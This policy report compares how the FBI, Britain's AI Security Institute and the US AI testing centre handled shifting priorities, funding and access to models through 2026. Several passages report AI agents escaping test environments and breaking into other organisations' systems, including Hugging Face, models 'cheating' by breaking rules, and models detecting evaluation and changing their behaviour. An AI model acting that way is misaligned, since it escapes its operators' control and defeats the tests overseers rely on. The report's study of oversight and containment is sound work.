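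The higher figure would be half of all agents, but it may include people who spent only part of their time on immigration, while the Post's figure may cover only those assigned to it. The Bureau's Atlanta office said its only role was to help transport detainees, for which it kept a rotating group of eight agents on call, out of about 250 in Georgia, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The FBI's new role in Georgia* (2026). Under such a rotation, many agents could do some immigration work while only a few were away from their other work at any time. A quarter of agents is therefore the safer estimate of the national shift, and even that is larger than the formal transfers of 2002.

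Some of the staff for this shift seem to have come from counterintelligence, which was second on Mueller's list. NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) cites five anonymous people familiar with the work, who said that in many field offices the squads that track foreign spies had only 50 to 60 per cent of their posts filled. Field office heads had moved agents and analysts to violent crime and immigration without replacing them because they knew what the leadership wanted, though Patel had not ordered it. After 2001, field offices had similarly taken more staff off criminal work than planned.

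The FBI called the report false and said that its counterintelligence task forces had grown to more than 1,500 people, including staff from other agencies. Patel has told Congress that the FBI had arrested more Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean spies under him than under any previous director, a claim that NPR could not verify. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that she would rather know how many spy networks the Bureau had exposed and halted. Agents can have good reason to watch a network for years without making an arrest, and this work is hard to report to a committee.

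Immigration work also required the Bureau to change how it worked less than intelligence had. Agents already knew how to arrest and transport people, and Patel reported more than 25,000 immigration-related arrests by September 2025. This probably helps explain why such a large shift happened within nine months, while analysts still lacked equal standing with agents more than a decade after 2001.

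Mueller's priorities thus survived a change of director but gave way, at least in part, when a president wanted something else. It is unknown how far counterterrorism work has shrunk, and the Bureau says it still addresses terrorism. In *What Congress Needs to Ask About the Investigations That Went Dark* (2026), Jason Houser, a former ICE chief of staff and a critic of the policy, urges the Congress that takes office in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers, to find out which investigations the agents left behind. Congress can demand records and testimony, but the law it passed in 2004 offers limited protection. It required the Bureau to have an intelligence directorate and an intelligence career service, and a director can keep both while sending the agents elsewhere.

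## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain recruited a new team for AI safety, whereas the FBI had to retrain people who had spent their careers on other work. But Britain placed the team in a department whose main job was economic growth. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on frontier models under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. That November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it had no legal existence apart from the department.

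The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave three reasons for the government to run its own tests: developers tested their own models, but to no common standard; some tests needed very sensitive national security knowledge that only governments had; and ministers could not make effective policy until they understood the technology better. Ministers promised "publicly accountable evaluations".

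By early 2025, under Keir Starmer's Labour government, DSIT was carrying out an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to create one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world.

### How it got staff and models without legal powers

Like the agencies Biber described, the institute could offer recruits a mission, but it also paid better than most of the civil service. Its job advertisements offer a "technical talent allowance" on top of the basic salary. The institute started with £100 million and priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, according to an early description reproduced by GrantForward, a research grant database. At that point it had just over 30 technical staff.

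It now has more than 100, and several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. According to the institute's website, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

Developers give the institute their models before release under voluntary agreements. In return, they get expert testing, some of it informed by secret knowledge about weapons that they could not obtain themselves. They may also have preferred a voluntary arrangement to a law. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) reports that a draft bill was due by the end of 2024 but never appeared. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

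The companies mostly kept cooperating as a law became less likely, which suggests that they valued the tests or the goodwill. But they could stop whenever they, or someone with power over them, wanted to.

### The renaming of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier models. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

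On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company and the government's new Sovereign AI unit would share ideas about using AI in public services and science, and ministers hoped to sign similar agreements with other developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to finding ways for Claude to help government agencies, and that Anthropic would keep working closely with the institute. Kyle was therefore responsible both for testing Anthropic's models and for a partnership meant to make wider use of them.

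Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Critics thought the institute's remit had narrowed, and on bias Kyle's own announcement supports them. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that DSIT would deal with bias outside the institute, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition, and through its work on checking that AI products are safe to adopt. This resembles the FBI's decision to leave many drug cases to another agency, and it depends on the other team continuing to exist. In July 2026 a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists where the department's main functions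 were moved but mentions neither programme.

Reducing bias is a separate goal from AI safety as defined at the start of this report, so dropping it did not necessarily mean less safety work. Research on loss of control was more important, and the new name could easily have led the institute to neglect it. "Security" usually implies an enemy, such as a terrorist or a hostile state, but a model might act against its operators' wishes without an enemy directing it.

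The February press release did not mention this danger, but Kyle raised it in his letter and his statement to Parliament. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". He told Parliament that the institute would be critical to understanding these risks.

### Control and alignment research after the change

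The institute's later work supports what Kyle said about loss of control. On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the Munich announcement, it opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists four topics for the fund, one of which is how people can monitor an AI system and intervene when it operates autonomously. The list also includes misuse and the protection of critical systems.

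A larger programme, the Alignment Project, followed. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. The programme began with a £15 million call for proposals, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. The AI Security Institute announced that by February 2026 the programme had chosen 60 projects and its total funding had reached £27 million. Some of the money came from outside the British government, from funders including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. Still, ministers would probably not have let the institute lead an international coalition on alignment if they had wanted to drop the subject.

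The government also still counted loss of control among the institute's purposes. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a government answer in the House of Lords in October 2025, listed risks from autonomous systems among the institute's research topics, along with cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse.

The institute even continued its research on AI's social effects. In early 2026 it began a partnership with ElevenLabs, a company that makes artificial voices, to study the "security and societal implications" of its technology. The online encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* also cites December 2025 newspaper coverage of research into how many British people had used AI for emotional support.

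The institute's growth makes the comparison less certain. It roughly tripled its technical staff, so work on loss of control could have expanded while becoming a smaller share of its work overall. Grant totals also don't show how its own researchers divide their time. Still, if the institute had seriously narrowed its safety work when it changed its name, there should be some sign of programmes closing, and the main programmes on control and alignment opened after the change.

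The security label seems to have protected this research by linking it to something ministers of any party already reward. Ministers also presented security as a means to growth. Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, introduced the March 2025 fund by saying people had to trust AI systems before the country could benefit from them. A year later her successor, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute worked with national security experts so that AI could deliver on its "potential for UK growth".

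The argument that safety work aids AI adoption treats growth and safety as complementary tasks, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms. They often are. For example, a hospital is more likely to buy an AI system if someone competent has looked for its weaknesses. But the argument gives no reason to act on a test that finds a popular model too dangerous to use, and ministers who have relied on it may not welcome that result.

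### What the 2026 tests found, and who acted on them

In April 2026 the institute tested Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and found it substantially better at carrying out cyber-attacks than earlier models. On 15 April, the week after Anthropic announced the model, ministers cited the result in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). They warned business leaders that AI models could now find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, work that had previously required rare expertise.

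The test clearly and quickly affected what ministers did. But in the letter they asked businesses to protect themselves and imposed nothing on Anthropic. They also gave up very little by sending it, because better computer security fits a growth policy.

The effect on developers is harder to judge. Asked about AI systems that might evade human control, Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models, and that its close relationship with developers allowed them to share information that reduced the risks (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, and had used it to identify risks in advance. These are ministers' accounts of their own government's work.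 They support the view that the institute helps developers find flaws, which the developers have their own reasons to fix. They don't show that it can persuade developers to delay a profitable release.

Some of the institute's other findings directly concern loss of control. It published a report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, after Anthropic admitted that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It has also studied what it calls cheating, when a model goes beyond its task or breaks rules it was told to follow. Its research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models grow more capable, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

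This is a problem for the institute's methods too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six ways of governing AI, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. A good result may then show only that a model behaves well during tests.

On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced plans to amend a cyber security bill, already before Parliament, to help protect organisations from loss-of-control risks. The government would look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. The institute would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department on how to contain AI agents that go wrong, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported.

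The institute's research may have prepared ministers for this step, but that summer's incidents probably mattered more. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and several developers had reported similar incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, complained that Narayan had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said even the reporting duty was only under consideration and might apply to the operators of essential services rather than the AI companies, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

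In the same speech Narayan told developers, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he had no power to make them comply. An MP, Anneliese Dodds, had earlier made the same point to ministers, saying that the institute's tests did not prevent Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that many of these images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. That leaves the police and existing regulators to act after the images have been made.

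These cases are good evidence that the institute does safety work and that ministers pay attention to it. They are much weaker evidence on whether ministers would put that work ahead of growth when the two conflict, because no minister had to give up anything significant. The law that Labour promised in 2024 would have required that choice, and the government let it lapse.

### Losing access to the models

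Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had access. British officials told the *Financial Times* that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, later wrote to MPs that Anthropic had given the model to nobody outside the United States, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

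Later that month *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the office that coordinates US cyber policy. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior American official defended the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed *Politico*'s report to Bloomberg. Burnham was at the United Nations in New York that week, arguing that the institute should play a leading role in AI safety worldwide.

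On 12 October Narayan said the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied the Americans himself and that he also credited King Charles's meeting with technology executives. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, and it isn't clear how many other models it missed. Asked how long the new access would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

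The interruption seems to have been short, but it revealed a weakness that more money or a better position in Whitehall could not fix. The institute's work depends on foreign companies that are subject to a foreign government. The security framing that protected the institute in London may even have made this dependence more of a problem. If Britain treats advanced models as a matter of national security, the United States has equally good reason to do the same, and to keep the newest models at home until its own officials have examined them.

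The episode also showed that the institute had powerful supporters. A minister and apparently the king helped restore its access, and few directorates in the British civil service could expect such help. A legal power to demand models would make access more secure, though Britain could hardly enforce it against a company that chose not to release its product there.

### Close to the prime minister and the intelligence services

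Before the reorganisation, the institute had direct access to the top of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI and had previously led an AI governance team at OpenAI. Its policy and operations staff included people from the prime minister's office and the national security agencies. In early 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

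These links help the institute test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, because testers need to know which facts are dangerous and the government keeps much of that knowledge secret. Intelligence officials also have a reason to care about results that an economics ministry might find inconvenient. But an institute that works with secret material can publish less of its work, and it may come to share the agencies' focus on attackers rather than accidents. The alignment grants suggest that its priorities had not shifted in this way by early 2026.

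Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, on 22 July 2026. He also set up an AI taskforce at the centre of government with its own prime ministerial adviser, and gave Narayan a seat at cabinet meetings. The institute has thus left a department that promoted the AI industry, but it still faces pressure for growth. The new taskforce has to seek growth and prosperity from AI, the Cabinet Office leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, and Narayan holds a second post in the business department.

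Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The institute is at greater risk of losing staff than most teams, because companies that pay far more want the same researchers.

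Parliament is the most obvious outside enforcer for a body like this, but in 2026 it had trouble getting a meeting. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked to see the institute in July and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then offered a date in the autumn recess, when MPs would be away. A change of government in July may explain some of the delay, but the institute was founded on a promise of publicly accountable evaluations.

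In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. She also objected that Clifford had taken a lobbying post at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder that supports the Alignment Project. Sunak, who founded the institute, has also become an adviser to Anthropic. The official advice on his appointment found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office with the job in mind. But a small group of people moves between the government and the companies the institute tests, and officials who hope for such a job may hesitate to offend a future employer.

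### Rising budgets without protection in law

The institute's funding has grown under both main parties. After the first £100 million, the government's 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The institute puts its annual budget at £66 million, so the £240 million would last a little over three and a half years. The equivalent US centre gets about $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

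In October 2026 the Treasury gave the institute another £120 million, nearly two years' budget, but did not say over what period it would be spent. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the money among measures against cyber-attacks and biological threats, and says Britain will gain the economic benefits of AI only if it can withstand these threats. A new laboratory for detecting biological threats will receive up to £200 million in free use of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The government is accepting large gifts for safety work from two companies whose models the institute has to evaluate.

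The 2026 Budget gave more to security than to growth. Security received more than £415 million of a package of over £700 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), while investment in British AI companies and related schemes received about £140 million. In the 2025 settlement, the institute's £240 million was 12 per cent of a £2 billion AI plan, and the fund for British AI companies could receive up to twice as much. However, most of the new security money will pay for defences against attackers, and less than a third will go to the institute.

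techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked the government to give the institute more money. Industries seldom lobby for a bigger regulator, and the request fits a body that finds flaws, lends Britain credibility and cannot fine anyone. Companies might be less enthusiastic if it could block their products. Its lack of power may therefore be one reason it has grown so easily.

No statute establishes the institute or guarantees its budget. Burnham transferred it between departments by announcing the change, and a prime minister could merge it with another team or close it in much the same way. Even so, it has kept its main work and increased its funding under three prime ministers from two parties. But all three wanted Britain to be prominent in AI safety.

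## The US centre for testing AI models

The United States set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory in the Commerce Department. NIST keeps the country's official standards of measurement and publishes technical guidance on subjects such as computer security. Firms help write this guidance and follow it voluntarily.

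*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts AI testing with car testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. NIST can do the equivalent of the crash test if a developer lends it a model, but it can't set a standard that developers have to meet.

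NIST was still a sensible choice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. Few such evaluations existed, and NIST's scientists specialise in finding consistent ways to measure things. Developers were also probably more willing to show unreleased models to a laboratory that could not punish them. The institute's partners came to include more than 200 universities, companies and foreign allies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

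The drawback was that the centre sat within the Department of Commerce. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the department's mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". A finding that a model is too dangerous to sell would not obviously help with that.

Biden's order had also required companies to give the government safety data on their advanced systems. President Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The institute remained, but it has since relied on developers' consent.

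### The first renaming

Early in 2025 *Wired* reported that managers had told the institute's staff to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in AI models. The managers had also encouraged "America First" work, such as testing tools that might strengthen the country's position in AI, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

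Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. His examples did not include loss of control, which was also absent from the British press release that February.

Otherwise the centre's duties hardly changed. It would still test models, negotiate voluntary agreements with developers, write guidance and act as the industry's main contact in government. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same".

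Lutnick did give the centre one job that had little to do with measurement, which was to represent the United States abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre would therefore be defending the companies whose models it tested. This conflict is milder than the one at the Minerals Management Service, because the centre can't restrain anyone directly. But the centre's staff would know that a critical report on an American model would give foreign regulators an argument for regulation.

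### New agreements and two lost directors

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. Its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from Biden's presidency, and it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the centre works with AI developers. Developers frequently supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got past them. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and further testing after a model's release. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of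 unreleased models. That is a lot of work for a small team, though the count doesn't show how thorough the tests were.

The centre's leadership was much less steady. In April it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House forced him out four days later. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Future candidates will have noticed that a director can lose the job within a week because of a previous employer, which matters in a field where many experts have worked for one of a few companies.

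Burns's successor, Chris Fall, led the centre when it announced the May agreements. He resigned in July after three months, according to *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese site TechNews based on a Reuters story. The head of NIST became acting director while continuing to run NIST, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

The Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the agreements from its website even sooner, without explanation. White House officials had told the centre in May to take it down while they finished an executive order. The removal did not cancel the agreements. In June the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still described the centre as having voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release.

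### The June order and the halt to published reports

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. On 2 June Trump signed a scaled-back version in private, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In the opening lines of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

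The order gave an important part of AI testing to other agencies. Trump told the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spy agency, to develop a classified measure of AI models' skill at cyber-attack and defence. The three would also set the skill level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. They had 60 days, or until 1 August according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

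Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. They can also decline. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licences or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the agencies may build on the centre's existing evaluations, so the centre could still contribute. But the new measurements cover only cyber skills, while the centre's agreements also cover biological and chemical weapons. Some officials complained that Trump had told a new group to do work the centre was already doing. In the same week, the White House published a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not the centre.

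About a week after the signing, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been pushing for security to count for more in model testing. Some colleagues saw the halt as a bid for control, people familiar with the matter told the Hindustan Times. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

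The centre has a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker, and some of the centre's results may depend on classified knowledge. Those reasons would justify withholding parts of a report, but they are weaker grounds for stopping all reports, and Britain's institute has continued to publish findings about Anthropic's models. The halt was also supposed to be temporary. The deadline for the new measurements passed on 1 August, and Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November the centre had still not resumed publishing them.

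The lack of public reports is a serious loss for an evaluation unit. Customers, reporters and legislators can use published findings, as opponents of a dam used the Army Corps's environmental studies. When findings aren't published, an official or a developer can ignore a bad result without anyone else noticing.

### What the centre still does

Two sources told Transformer that the centre was still evaluating models and doing research, as it had since Biden's presidency. Many people consider its staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

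In October the centre published guidance with the NSA and CISA on how developers should handle incidents while training and testing AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance covers AI agents that act without instruction and undermine the rules or safeguards their operators set. OpenAI's agents had done this in July when they broke into Hugging Face. The guidance recommends ten practices, including watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. The centre adapted these practices from NIST's existing advice on computer security incidents and from its experience of testing models.

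This work concerns loss of control, which Lutnick had not mentioned in 2025. As in London, describing the work as security seems to have made it possible. A cyber agency can treat an AI agent that breaks out of a test much like any other intruder, so NIST could add the subject to advice it had been giving for years. All ten practices are voluntary, as is usual for NIST guidance. They are also general, so they don't replace the missing assessments of how particular models had performed.

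There is less evidence that the centre's testing changes anything. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by Britain's institute but none found by the American centre. Secrecy could partly explain this, since a developer may fix a flaw found in a classified test without mentioning it.

The centre also had little part in the government's main decisions about AI models in 2026. When the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. But the outcome came from a struggle among people who had influence with the president, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The centre was also marginal when officials delayed and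 then approved GPT-5.6. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with the law, which doesn't require anyone in the government or at the companies to listen to the centre.

OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has been one of its defenders. The company talked to officials about preserving the centre's power and asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Its motives may resemble those of techUK, which lobbied for the British institute. OpenAI also had a new reason to prefer a civilian laboratory it knew, because national security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release.

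### The two budget figures

Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the centre. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to the government's computer systems, has also lent it $10 million over two years, adding $5 million a year. This is why the ABC News story gives the centre's funding as $10 million a year, while Transformer gives it as about $15 million for 2026.

The two reports also compare the centre with Britain's institute differently, because they use different figures for the centre's budget. One puts it at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The other puts it at $15 million and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a similar British budget, of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

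Britain's institute also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. The American centre's advantage is that the leading developers are American, so a foreign government can't easily cut off its access to them. The White House reportedly tried to cut off the British institute's access in September.

### Closer to the White House

By mid-October the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September Trump had signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents other than statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). No statute sets out the centre's duties, so an administration can change them about as easily as it changed the name.

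On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to CNA's account of the story, the three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. A White House official cited coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If Cairncross accepted, he was already co-managing the centre when he stopped its reports.

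The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November. Two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It isn't clear whether the three officials ever moved, or whether this informal arrangement replaced the plan. An informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to examine, because nobody has to publish a request to keep the White House informed. Burgum, by contrast, merged the offshore drilling bureaus through a published order that anyone could read and criticise.

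Supporters of the change argue that the centre had expertise but almost no influence. Its staff had tested a model days before the government restricted it, but the tests hardly affected the decision. If some of them worked beside the officials who decide, they could explain test results before a decision instead of learning about it afterwards. Supporters also think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. Britain's experience gives their argument some support, since its institute had close links to the prime minister and much more influence across government than the American centre.

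Critics worry that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, which has mostly policed itself. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but the critics have some grounds for concern because White House officials had already removed a director and stopped the reports.

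White House officials disagree, so they might not always want the results softened. Cairncross and Bessent wanted more attention to security, while Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow companies down. A centre that answers to Cairncross might find it easier to warn about cyber-attacks, which are his responsibility, than about biological weapons or loss of control. Its testing could then become more influential but cover fewer risks.

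The centre could have both influence and independence if it briefed the White House first and published a summary afterwards. Instead, it stopped publishing and then moved closer to the president's staff. If the staff ignore or tone down a finding, few people outside the executive branch will be able to object.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI work across the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President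 JD Vance and Bessent are also members. None of these officials comes from the Commerce Department.

Trump said that the Force should "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton told an interviewer that "the risk of not being first is high". The Force therefore began with its own built-in priority, keeping the US in the lead, although most of its first tasks concern risk.

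After its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". The Force has 120 days to recommend what part the government should play in AI, which gives it until mid-February 2027 if the count began at the October meeting. According to STL.News, the Force will also look at how AI incidents are reported and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

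The centre has worked on all three of the report's subjects, so the council is a slightly odd choice to write it. The council can ask the centre for help, but the report will inform the Force's recommendations, which could decide whether the centre's role grows or shrinks further.

### The accord with AI companies

The White House also negotiated safety promises directly with the companies. On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump called this "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that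 at the event Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

On 3 December, members of the Force met the companies and set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, according to a Semafor report relayed in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates.

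| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls on models that access systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

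These goals are easy to check, because they depend on whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. It is much harder to judge whether the auditor is any good, and each company chooses its own. None of the four goals commits a company to publish the auditor's findings or to delay a model because of them.

The accord is not legally binding, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. American nuclear utilities also set up a body to inspect one another after Three Mile Island, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could still shut down a plant that failed.

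None of the four goals gives the centre a role, but it could help. Six companies are each about to write their own minimum standards, and their auditors may have no common method for checking them. NIST exists to solve this kind of problem. The centre could, for example, design a standard test of whether an AI agent stays within the limits its operators set. If the companies wrote that test into their auditors' contracts, it would become binding without a new law. The October guidance would be a natural starting point, but the companies or the administration would have to want the centre's help.

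Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and their oversight plans cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A committee could subpoena the assessments that the centre has not published since June and compare them with what the companies' auditors report, though its members might have to read some of the assessments in a secure room.

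## Old powers used on AI in the United States

The US testing centre can't stop a company from releasing a model, but another part of the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company supplies technology to foreigners. In June 2026 the department used that power against Anthropic, which then took its two newest models offline worldwide. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, began investigating AI companies the same summer. Both agencies used powers that Congress had given them for other purposes, so neither needed a new law.

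### A bureau that licenses exports

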